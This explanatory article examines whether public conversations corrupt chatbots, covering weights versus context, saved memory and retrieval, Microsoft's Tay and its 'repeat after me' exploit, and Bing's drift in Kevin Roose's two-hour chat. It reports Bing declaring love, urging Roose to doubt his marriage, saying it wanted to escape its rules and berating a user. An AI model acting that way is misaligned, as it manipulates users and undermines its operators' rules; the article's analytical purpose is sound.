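# Why people fear that talking to the public will corrupt or destabilise conversational AI, and what the evidence shows

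## What the fear claims and how a conversation can change a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones today, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from a very large body of text and write by predicting what comes next. Companies open these systems to the public knowing that some people will be abusive and that many more will type things no tester thought of. Many observers expect this to end badly. This expectation is older than today's models, and the example people usually cite is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and withdrew within a day.

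The fear contains two claims that are easily confused. The absorption claim is that a chatbot takes in harmful material from users and keeps it, so that a slur typed by one person later appears in a stranger's conversation. The provocation claim is that ordinary people with no technical training can get a chatbot to produce replies its developers never foresaw. Absorption requires some trace of the user's words to outlast the conversation and affect later replies. But a chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations can still produce something appalling when a user provokes it in a way nobody tested.

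A screenshot of a chatbot using a slur fits either claim equally well. Telling them apart requires opening a fresh conversation from an unconnected account, several times because replies vary by chance, and checking whether the slur appears there too.

### Training, and why the weights stay fixed

The behaviour of a language model depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model completes the sentence more or less at random. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely, and repeats this over millions of sentences. The model handles text in units called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks.

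This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it further to behave like an assistant. In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, describes the two usual methods. In instruction tuning, the model trains on curated pairs of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning, training makes the model more likely to produce replies that score well; the score, or reward signal, can come from a person, a program or another model. Lin stresses that both methods alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. A chatbot's good behaviour is therefore part of the model rather than a separate filter, and further training on bad material could in principle weaken it.

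When training ends, the developer saves a version of the weights, called a checkpoint, and may test it and release it. From then on the weights stay fixed while the model answers. Computing a reply reads the weights and writes nothing to them, so after a million abusive messages they are the same numbers as before. At each step the model computes

P(next token | context, weights),

the probability of every possible next token given the text in front of it. The software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Leaving aside any filters that a company places around the model, and the settings that govern the picking, only three things can make a reply come out differently: other weights, another context, or another random draw. The random draw is why the same question can get different answers on different occasions, as OpenAI tells its users, and why one odd reply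 is poor evidence that anything has changed. A user can alter the context at once. The weights are out of reach until somebody trains the model again.

### What goes into the context

The context is all the text that the model receives when it writes a reply: instructions, the conversation so far, and anything the software has fetched. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the data the model trained on. A chat feels continuous because the software resends the conversation, including the model's earlier replies, at every turn. Many current Claude models accept up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a chat nears the limit, the app has the model write a summary that replaces the original text.

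The user writes only part of the context. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer or the operator who runs the product, comes before the user's words. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation to provide current information and encourage habits such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises it periodically. A revision can change how a chatbot behaves for everybody overnight, without any change to the weights or any action by users, so a chatbot that seems to have picked something up from the public may instead have a revised system prompt.

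Saved memory is a set of notes from earlier conversations that a product stores outside the model and later puts back into the context. In the example from Anthropic's tutorial, a user states a preference on a Tuesday and Claude writes it down. When the user starts a new conversation on Thursday, the product inserts the note before the user's first message. Users do not always ask for these notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory in 2024 relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something, but since April 2025 a background process has also compiled memories from past chats.

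Retrieval means fetching outside text, such as web pages or posts, into the context. xAI's *X Search* documents one such tool, which lets Grok search posts on the social network X by keyword or meaning, and fetch a post together with the posts above it and the replies below.

### Three kinds of memory

Lin distinguishes three kinds of memory. Parametric memory is what the weights encode, a lossy compression of the training data. Contextual memory is the text the model is currently processing. External memory is whatever the product stores outside the model, such as logs, user profiles, documents and saved notes. Confusing these leads to two opposite errors, believing that a chatbot accumulates every conversation and believing that it generates each reply in isolation. Users hold versions of both. In the interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*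 (2025), some participants believed that a chatbot's memory lasts only for one dialogue, while others thought of it as an extension of the training data.

Lin proposes asking where the information is stored, how the product reuses it and under what policy, rather than whether the model remembers someone. External memory, such as a chat log on a company's servers, affects a chatbot's behaviour only when software copies it into a context or a developer trains on it.

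### The routes

There are five ways in which a user's words can come to affect what a chatbot writes.

| Route | Where the change sits | Who else it can reach | How long it lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The context | Nobody outside that conversation | Until the chat ends or the text drops out of the context | Starting a new chat |
| Saved memory | Notes outside the model, which the product copies into later contexts | Normally nobody else; it follows the same user into later chats | Until the user deletes the note or the product rewrites it | Deleting the note and also the chat or file it came from |
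| Public text that the system reads back | A web page or post, which retrieval copies into the context | Anyone whose question leads the system to fetch it | As long as the text stays public and searchable | Taking the text down, making the account private, or excluding the source from searches |
| Chat logs in later training | The company's logs, then the weights of a later model | Every user of that later model | Until further training changes it or the developer replaces the model | Before training, opting out or filtering; afterwards, retraining or restoring an earlier checkpoint |
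| User ratings as a reward signal | Records of ratings, often a separate scoring model, then the weights | Every user of the later model | Until further training changes it or the developer replaces the model | Dropping or reweighting the signal, then retraining or restoring an earlier checkpoint |

When a user types a slur and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the slur enters the context of that conversation whether or not the chatbot complies. If it does comply, its reply joins the context too, and each later reply continues a transcript in which the assistant uses slurs. This can start drift within one conversation, a gradual change in behaviour as the chat goes on. The provocation claim applies most directly here, because no effect has to outlast the chat. A stranger who opens a conversation with the same model at the same moment gets the same weights and a context without the slur. Some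 users interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* start a new chat when a chatbot gets stuck on a flawed instruction, which works for text that exists only in the context.

Starting a new chat does not remove the influence of an earlier one if the product has saved a note about the user. The note might record that the user enjoys offensive jokes, which can affect the next conversation even if the note contains no slur. OpenAI warns in *Memory in ChatGPT* that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, so a user has to delete both to remove the information. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" reduces references to the information but leaves the source in place. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Temporary chats create no memories. The effect of a saved memory stays within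 one account, so the user who encouraged the bad behaviour is the one who encounters it later.

Public text, however, can reach another user's conversation. Suppose the user typed the slur to Grok in a public thread on X. If somebody else later asks Grok what people are saying about the same topic, a search could bring up the thread and put the slur in the second person's context, without any change to the model's weights. Grok may then quote the slur, paraphrase it or leave it out. X tells users that making an account private keeps their posts out of Grok's answers and its training. Developers who build on Grok can exclude up to 20 accounts from a search, but xAI says this setting has no effect when Grok fetches a thread, so an excluded person's reply could still be included.

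A public post can also affect a model's weights more slowly, through pretraining. OpenAI may train on public forums, blogs and posts, after using filters meant to remove hate speech and other unwanted material. A post that gets past the filters becomes a tiny part of the next model's pretraining data.

The private version of the exchange can reach training too. As the company explains in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, while business accounts are out by default. What a model would learn from the log depends on how the developer uses it. If the log serves as an example to imitate, and the chatbot repeated the slur in it, then training makes repetition more likely. If the developer pairs the same request with a refusal, training pushes the other way. The developer may also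 throw the log out, or use it to train a separate program that detects abuse. In Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company reserves the right to train its safety team's models on conversations flagged for review. So the bare fact that a company trains on chats does not establish absorption. One has to know what the training rewarded or copied. (Someone who places bad material in the logs on purpose, in order to change the model, is engaged in data poisoning.)

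If the slur does get into the weights, it affects every user of that model, and no account setting can remove it. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that opting out stops future use of a person's stored chats, but their data stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained.

A user who gives the slur a thumbs up is providing user feedback, which also includes choices between two replies and other reactions from ordinary users. A developer can turn this feedback into a reward signal, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one way of doing this with the Meta AI chatbot, whose users can attach a "love" reaction to a reply. About 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers assembled a dataset of a million examples, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation,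 and raised the share of loved replies in it to 10%. They used this dataset to train a reward model, a second model that scores a reply by how likely users are to love it. They then trained the chatbot against that score and two others, one for helpfulness, based on the preferences of expert annotators, and one that penalises harmful replies.

Under such a scheme, a reply containing a slur could score well on love and badly on safety, and the outcome would depend on how the developer weighs the scores. Even if the user's text is never copied, enough votes approving such replies would lead the reward model to favour other crude replies, including replies to people who never typed a slur.

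Rating a response can also make a chat log available for training. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to a thumbs up or down even when the user has opted out of training, and X has the same rule for Grok. Anthropic stores a rated conversation for up to five years, unlinked from the user's identity, and may train on it.

Live retraining is a faster version of the chat-log and ratings routes. The developer trains the model on fresh conversations or reactions within hours or days and puts the new weights into service, so the storage, reach and remedies are the same as in the last two rows of the table. This leaves less time to inspect the material or test the checkpoint. It also shortens the feedback loop, the process in which a model's outputs affect the data or scores that later shape it, because people's reactions to the model's replies soon help set its new weights.

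Users often cannot tell from a company's wording whether their conversations will change what a chatbot says to other people. X warns that opting out of training does not prevent a deployed model, in features such as recommendations, from "learning as a result of its normal use". That could refer to text in the context, a stored profile of the user or new weights, and only new weights would carry one person's slur to everybody else.

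## Microsoft's Tay and common beliefs about how chatbots learn

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. Teams from Microsoft's research division and its search engine, Bing, had built Tay for users aged 18 to 24 and made it write like a 19-year-old American woman. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that Tay told jokes, shared horoscopes, played Two Truths and a Lie and invited people to send selfies for comment. A Microsoft researcher who worked on Tay described it to a reporter as entertainment. Officially, it was also an experiment in "conversational understanding".

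Microsoft told users that talking to Tay would change it. Tay's website, quoted by Snopes (2016), promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", so that the experience could become more personal. Walker (2016) reported that one of the developers had said much the same to BuzzFeed on launch day. But Microsoft also said it had built Tay using material that predated the launch, including anonymised public data, which it called Tay's primary source, and material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. It did not explain how conversations would change the program, or whether something Tay picked up from one user would carry over to its conversations with others.

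Within hours, Tay's tweets included praise of Hitler, denial of the Holocaust and abuse of Zoe Quinn, a video game designer who had already been the target of an online harassment campaign. Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours. Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets, about a hundred a minute, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Neff and Nagy give 93,000, a count from the end of April, after Microsoft had deleted some of them. AFP reported in *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) that many of the deleted tweets survived as screenshots. A screenshot usually leaves out what the user had typed first.

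Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," the company said in a statement that Ingram (2016) reported on 24 March. TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it* includes a later statement, in which the company blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published an apology. He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. His team had filtered material, run user studies and stress-tested the bot but had overlooked this attack, and he accepted full responsibility for the oversight. Reporters in the BBC's *Tay* and in PCWorld noticed at once that Lee did not describe the vulnerability.

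Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on five days after the apology. Tay flooded its followers' feeds and tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, amusing some 200,000 followers, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016). Microsoft then made the account private.

### Where the offensive tweets came from

Users may have dictated Tay's offensive tweets, Tay may have learned them from users, or they may have come from the material Microsoft built Tay on. Only the second explanation would make Tay a case of a chatbot absorbing what the public says to it, but people usually cite Tay as though that explanation were established.

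There is strong evidence that users dictated many of Tay's offensive tweets. Tay had a function that copied text. A user wrote "repeat after me", Tay agreed, the user typed a sentence, and Tay posted it under its own name. Davi Ottenheimer's blog post *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016) describes how people then took a screenshot of only the last step, which made the sentence look like Tay's own opinion. Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of the tweets and that dictation was almost always behind the objectionable ones. That is hard to check, because the sample he published was small and, as he acknowledged, not random. But The Verge's reporter searched the tweets separately and also found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed.

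The timing also suggests that abuse alone did not corrupt Tay. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00, users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people enjoy provoking outsiders, opened a thread about Tay. They baited it for nearly six hours without, in Thomas's judgement, corrupting it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on "repeat after me", and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on /pol/ with a worked example. If abuse alone could corrupt Tay within a day, some sign of it should have appeared during those six hours. This evidence is not decisive, because a program that took in new conversations in batches would also have shown no change at first.

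Thomas originally believed that the command made Tay both repeat the dictated words and store them for reuse in other conversations. Many people assumed this at the time, according to PCWorld. Thomas then looked for a case in which dictated text turned up later without the command, found none, and withdrew the claim on the same page.

Thomas's theory about where the command came from is weaker. *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016) traces it to ALICE, a free chatbot library that works by hand-written rules. One version of ALICE had a rule for "repeat after me", but the scripted reply dismissed the request and proposed a proper conversation. When Thomas tried the phrase on a live copy, it replied with three dots. Only a different command, "repeat this", made it copy his words. Thomas had no access to Tay's code, and the command may have come from somewhere else,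 but the case for dictation does not depend on its origin.

Most of the press reported that Tay had learned its offensive views from users. Even The Verge put its findings about copying under a headline saying that Twitter had "taught" Tay to be racist. The best evidence for this account is the tweets that nobody dictated. In the part of The Verge's article that Zeus News carried, Tay called feminism a cult and a cancer, and elsewhere said it loved feminism. It also both praised Caitlyn Jenner, the former Olympic athlete who had come out as a transgender woman the year before, and insulted her in transphobic terms. No user had asked it to repeat either remark about her.

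Tay also had a plausible way to learn from users. Microsoft had based it on the technology of XiaoIce, its Chinese chatbot, which could store and search past exchanges and use them to rank possible replies. If the store includes users' recent messages, one person's insult can become a candidate reply to someone else within hours, without retraining. Dennis Mortensen, who ran a startup that made a scheduling assistant, thought this likely, suggesting in a report preserved in the AI Incident Database that Tay's store of text grew continually and included users' exact conversations. Like everybody else, he was inferring this from the outside.

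Simple bots of this kind can absorb abuse. Thomas quoted a developer on the forum Hacker News whose own chatbot became casually racist a day or two after it went live. The developer used the logs to trace the change to one particularly vitriolic user. He left the bot running instead of wiping it, and after some months of conversation with other people, its racist remarks became rarer but never quite stopped. This is one anecdote from an anonymous source, but it includes log evidence connecting one person's words to what the bot later told others, which is missing from every public account of Tay.

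Some of Tay's offensive output may have come from the material it started with. The Guardian and The Verge printed an exchange in which a user, after some unremarkable chat, asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The Verge, in the copy held by the AI Incident Database, suggested that Tay was learning from some of what people told it. Thomas read the same tweet as an ordinary error by a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text. On this reading, the program had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, and then attached all three to the wrong man. Similarly, an MIT Technology Review reporter who asked Tay to choose between Katy Perry and Taylor Swift later received a sentence about Swift and rape.

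The Smerity.com blog post *TayAndYou* gave the bluntest version of this explanation. It argued that Tay was toxic before it met the public, and that the media preferred the story in which the internet corrupted it. It blamed poor filtering of the text Microsoft had collected, including tweets. Microsoft maintained that it had cleaned and filtered its public data. Some filtering did exist, because Tay gave stock replies about Gamergate, the harassment campaign that had targeted Quinn.

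Tay's contradictory remarks about feminism and Jenner cannot show whether it learned them from users after its launch, because both the praise and the insults were common on Twitter long before 23 March. Searching Tay's data from the eve of the launch for the phrases it produced the next day would settle the question. Microsoft could have run that search but never published one. It also did not disclose what the vulnerability was, whether "repeat after me" was a deliberate feature or a leftover from development, or whether a conversation changed Tay for everybody, for one user or for nobody. Users dictated most of the worst tweets that anyone has traced back through their threads. The rest could be learning or old material, and nobody has publicly documented a case in which Tay repeated one user's words, unprompted, to another.

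So Tay is much better evidence that users can provoke a chatbot into saying bad things than that a chatbot absorbs what users tell it. Users found the command within a day and needed no technical skill to do it.

### XiaoIce

Microsoft had reasons to expect a calmer launch. XiaoIce had been talking to people in China since 2014, and Lee wrote in his apology that it had 40 million users. Neff and Nagy report 20 million registered users and more than ten billion conversations. (The News-Letter's figure of 400 million appears to be a mistake, since the paper also said this audience was about 200 times the size of Tay's, and 200 times Tay's 200,000 followers is 40 million.) XiaoIce's designers had made idle chatter central to it. It expressed opinions, behaved capriciously and deflected questions it could not answer, and people turned to it after a break-up or after losing a job.

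XiaoIce complicates the belief that learning from the public corrupted Tay. The head of its development team wrote that it had entered "a self-learning and self-growing loop". If this was literally true, XiaoIce had been learning from millions of people for well over a year without a scandal on Tay's scale, so exposure to the public alone cannot be enough to corrupt such a system. If he was exaggerating, Microsoft's claims about Tay's learning warrant the same scepticism.

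People have offered several reasons for the different outcomes of Tay and XiaoIce. The BBC's reporter attributed them to western users, who found the temptation to corrupt the bot too great. The News-Letter reported speculation that Chinese censorship helped, because the authorities quickly remove controversial statements. Neff and Nagy point out that XiaoIce ran on Chinese social networks that are less public than Twitter, which already had a reputation for harassment, but they doubt that platform features explain everything. Tay's worst replies were tweets that anyone could see and photograph, whereas an equally bad reply in a private chat might never have reached a journalist. Because the two products differed in language, data, audience and platform, it is impossible to isolate one cause. It is also unclear whether XiaoIce ever had a command like "repeat after me".

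### How people assigned the blame

Neff and Nagy focused on what people made of Tay more than on how it worked. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay's actions or personality, each posted by a different user between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They sorted the tweets by theme and found two dominant reactions.

In one reaction, people saw Tay as a victim, describing it as naive and vulnerable, a mirror that Twitter had spoiled. One user cited the proverb that it takes a village to raise a child and remarked on what happens when the village is Twitter. Others blamed millennials or saw Tay as a reflection of American politics. In the other reaction, people saw Tay as a threat and compared it to Skynet, the computer network in *The Terminator*. Neff and Nagy observe that these views contradict each other, since in the first the technology is neutral until bad people corrupt it, while in the second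 it has already slipped out of human control. The study does not establish how common either view was, because it gives no counts and people who tweet under a hashtag are not a representative sample of the public. But it does show the absorption story forming within two weeks of the launch.

Neff and Nagy find both views unsatisfying and propose the term "symbiotic agency" for what happens when people and a program act through each other. Tay's tweets resulted from both Microsoft's code and what strangers chose to do with it. Their choices depended on what they believed the bot could do, which Neff and Nagy call its imagined affordances. A company that advertises a bot as something the public can teach should therefore expect some people to try to teach it to swear, whether or not it can learn.

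Neff and Nagy say they did not set out to explain how or why Tay became antisocial, but they also write that its "learning algorithms replicated the worst racism and sexism of Twitter very quickly". Scholars who cite them for the idea that Tay learned its racism are relying on that sentence, which Neff and Nagy could not have tested with the tweets they studied.

Within days of the Tay incident, a commentator at the Future of Life Institute (2016) noted that much of the coverage gave the impression that Twitter had ruined an innocent little chatbot, and that people tended to blame the trolls for trolling rather than the designers for failing to make the bot troll-proof.

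In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) hold the developers responsible. They define learning software as any software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Conventional code is fixed at release, and somebody on the team understands it well enough to trace an error to its cause. Because learning software keeps changing its code after release, nobody can be confident about what it will do. They therefore argue that learning software always has the sort of vulnerability Lee described, and that developers should expect it. Adapting the legal maxim about ignorance of the law, they say that ignorance of a program's future behaviour is no excuse for releasing it.

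They derive four demands from this. Developers should control the environment in which the software first learns. Law and regulation should protect the public, with something like the review boards that approve experiments on human subjects. Developers should be candid about what they do not know. They should also test for longer, with more filters and safeguards, before anyone outside is affected. They also think that Microsoft's staff should have checked Tay's output during the first day, so that the public saw none of the offensive tweets and the attackers never learned whether they had succeeded. This would have been a sizeable but feasible job, requiring ten reviewers at a time to check a hundred tweets a minute at six seconds each.

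Miller and colleagues assume that Tay misbehaved because it learned, and this is the weak point in their argument. If the worst tweets came from a function that copied users' words, the defect was in fixed code, and ordinary testing should have caught it, as Thomas argued in 2016. Their demand for human checking still holds, since a reviewer would stop a dictated slur as readily as a learned one. Their more general warning about learning software does not easily apply to today's chatbots. A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers, so by their own definition it is not learning software until somebody retrains it.

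### What people believe now

Microsoft shut Tay down a decade ago, and many more people now use chatbots. They often misunderstand how these systems work, but their mistakes are not always the ones that the fear of corruption depends on.

The most useful figures come from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, which published the full data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) is an independent analysis of that data. In the survey, 86% of respondents knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, but far fewer knew how chatbots learn to do this.

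| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How do AI systems learn to write? | They read huge amounts of text (the most accurate answer) | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What is the AI doing when it replies? | Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Guessing which words should come next (the most accurate answer) | 28% |
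| | Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | Passing on what a human in the background writes | 6% |

Regular chatbot users understood what happens during a reply little better than respondents overall. Among regular users, 27% chose the right answer and 44% chose the database answer, nearly the same as the figures for all respondents. Frequent users and college graduates did better when asked how the systems learn.

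None of the answers in the published analysis was that a chatbot learns from its conversations with the public, so people who believe this had no obvious way to say so. These numbers therefore don't measure how many people fear that users will corrupt a chatbot. Someone who pictures a database may suppose that users' messages go into it, and would then expect a slur to come out again in another conversation. Someone else may picture a reference work that only the company edits, and would not expect this. The third of respondents who think that programmers wrote the rules should, to be consistent, worry about programmers rather than other users.

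No known survey directly asks people whether one person's chat changes what a chatbot tells someone else. The closest evidence comes from interviews, in which users have disagreed about whether a chatbot remembers anything after a conversation ends. A few dozen interviews can show that people hold both beliefs, but not how common each one is.

In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) used focus groups to study folk theories, the informal explanations people form for technology whose workings they cannot see. Participants formed their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from using chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The theories covered where a chatbot gets its knowledge, what it is like and what to expect of it, and they influenced how people used chatbots. If a system trains on conversations or ratings, these beliefs could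 affect its training data, since people who think they are teaching it may write differently from people who think they are looking something up.

Broader polls show that the public is worried about AI, but they reveal little about whether people think chatbots learn from their users. In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 US adults what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, which people were already citing about Tay in 2016. About half had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, but only 18% felt extremely or very confident in using a chatbot. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using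 AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% did not trust companies to manage AI responsibly and 67% did not trust the government to regulate it.

Verasight surveyed 353 US adults in September 2025 for *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*. It found that 37% thought their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% thought it does not, and the rest were unsure. Even with a margin of error of nearly seven points, a substantial minority credit the assistant with intentions, and they might easily believe that it could pick up bad intentions from the people it talks to.

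### Why the belief is easy to hold

It is understandable to think that chatbots pick up bad habits from the public, partly because companies have said they do. Microsoft advertised Tay as a bot that got smarter with conversation, and when Tay turned offensive, the company's first explanation began with the words "As it learns". A reader in 2016 had no reason to doubt this. The term "machine learning" adds to the confusion. Engineers use it mostly for what happens before release, but to other people it sounds as if the machine is learning from whoever is talking to it at the moment.

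Experts also compared Tay to a child. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, told TechRepublic that one has to teach a system what is inappropriate "like we do with children", and likened a system that learns from bad examples to a human raised by wolves. Louis Rosenberg, the founder of Unanimous AI, compared Tay to a parrot in a seedy bar. (Both remarks are in a report preserved by the AI Incident Database.) The BBC's account of Microsoft's apology described Tay's views as the result of nurture rather than nature. These comparisons suit training reasonably well, since training data shapes a model's output, but they mislead about conversation. Unlike a child, a language model can take in a conversation without any chance of learning from it, and its developers can restore it to an earlier state.

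Ordinary use also seems to confirm the belief. If a user mentions a nut allergy in March and the chatbot leaves walnuts out of a recipe in April, it has learned something in the everyday sense. The screen doesn't show that the answer drew on a saved note, or that the note applies only to that account. A chatbot may also grow ruder over a long, rude conversation, and the user will naturally guess that it has changed for everyone. Repetition can create the same impression, as it did with Tay and with Grok in 2026.

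The belief is partly true, since some companies train later models on people's chats. Someone who types something vile today and expects a stranger to receive it tomorrow is wrong about the speed, and probably about the result, but right that public conversations can end up in a model's weights. The most accurate answer the survey offered about how chatbots learn was "read huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles", but it omits training on conversations.

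## How a single conversation can push a chatbot into odd behaviour

A chatbot's replies can change a great deal over a two-hour conversation while its weights stay the same, because the context grows with every message and the model picks each word partly at random. This can happen without a hostile user or any carryover from other people's chats.

### How earlier messages shape later ones

By the tenth exchange of a conversation, the context holds nine earlier messages from the user and nine replies from the model. The probability of any particular reply is then

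p(reply | system prompt, earlier turns, latest message),

which is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens. The calculation is the same at the tenth turn as at the first, but the input is different.

The input matters because the model learned to continue text, and continuing a text well depends on what sort of text it is. Conversations usually keep their tone, whether polite or quarrelsome, so earlier lines are evidence about later ones.

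A toy calculation shows how quickly such evidence can build up. Suppose every conversation is either a help session or a quarrel, the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of a help session, and a hostile line is five times as likely in a quarrel. Three hostile lines multiply the odds of a quarrel by 125, which raises its probability to about 56%. A fourth raises it to about 86%. The arithmetic is the same whether the user or the model wrote the lines, so the model's own rudeness also makes further rudeness more likely.

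A real model contains no such list of two, and its later training makes it likely to answer as a courteous assistant even when the user is rude. The effect is usually much weaker than in the example, but it works in the same direction and applies to warmth, flattery and mysticism as much as to insults.

### Chance

Because the software draws each token at random, it will occasionally produce an unlikely reply. If one reply in a thousand is bizarre, the chance of seeing at least one is about 0.5% in a five-turn chat and 9.5% in a hundred-turn chat. A million five-turn chats would include roughly 5,000 with a bizarre reply, enough for many screenshots to circulate online. These figures assume that each reply is independent of the last, which is too optimistic because a bizarre reply stays in the context and makes another more likely.

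A setting called temperature controls how far the software strays from the most likely token. Setting it to zero, so that the software always picks that token, does not eliminate the problem. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) ran the same tasks repeatedly and measured the gap between a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) and its bad ones (the 10th) on a scale of 0 to 100. Lowering the temperature from one to zero cut GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received the whole task in one message, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when it received the task piece by piece over a conversation. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did not improve at all in conversation.

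A single conversation can push a chatbot into odd behaviour partly because small differences compound. One different word in an early reply changes the input to every later step, and it may also change what the user types next. In practice, large models are not perfectly repeatable even at temperature zero.

### Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of testers. On the evening of 14 February Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to it for two hours. His column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), made their exchange the best-known example of a chatbot going wrong in a long conversation. According to his account in The Ringer (2023), he began because he had seen screenshots from people who were testing the bot's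 limits.

The published transcript shows Bing changing gradually. At first it declined to reveal its internal code name, said it felt good about its rules and denied wanting to change any of them. Roose then asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide. Bing gave an encyclopaedic summary of the idea and doubted that it had a shadow self. After Roose encouraged it, Bing wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, and Roose replied that he liked its honesty. By this point the context held pages of confession and sympathy, much of it written by the model.

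After about an hour Bing said that its name was Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it, and told Roose, "I'm in love with you." Roose had not asked for this and tried to change the subject, but Bing kept returning to it and told him that he did not love his wife. When he asked for help with buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and links, then went back to declaring its love, with two hours of text still in its context.

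Roose acknowledged he had pushed the system out of its comfort zone. He suggested that his questions might have created a context that made unhinged replies more likely, or that the model was drawing on science fiction about seductive machines. Both could be true, since a model learns patterns from its training data and the conversation affects which ones it reproduces. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said he did not know why Bing had declared its love for Roose, but that the length and range of the chat might have contributed.

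Other users got odd behaviour from ordinary requests, without trying to provoke it. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* describes a user who asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing wrongly insisted that the film was not out because it was still 2022, and when the user corrected it, it called the user "unreasonable and stubborn". After that, the context contained a dispute in which the model had already defended a false claim.

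Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful replies in the wrong tone. It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would not encounter it. That description fits Roose's conversation better than it fits the *Avatar* exchange.

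Long sessions with Bing were uncommon. A Microsoft spokesperson said that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages (Prakash, 2023, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*). Soon afterwards, Microsoft limited everyone to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and its reply as a turn. In the post announcing the limit, Microsoft said that about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, and that the context had to be cleared at the end of each session so that the model would not get confused. Users could also clear it themselves by clicking a broom icon.

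This remedy makes sense only if the problem was in the conversation's context, since clearing a chat does not change the model's weights. But Microsoft did not publish figures on odd replies before and after the limit, and it was updating the product daily, so the limit's own effect is unknown.

### How instructions lose their hold

Researchers began to measure drift within a conversation soon after the Bing episode. Li, Liu and colleagues studied how long a chatbot keeps following its system prompt in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). They had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with a different instruction, such as to answer only in French or to be joyful. They then went back to each round, replaced the other speaker's message with a test question, and used a short program to score whether the reply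 still followed the instruction. They ran 200 conversations with random pairs drawn from 100 system prompts.

Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 both drifted substantially from their instructions within the eight rounds, even though the conversations included no attempt to corrupt them. The Llama model also gradually adopted the instructions given to the other model in the conversation, though it had seen only that model's replies.

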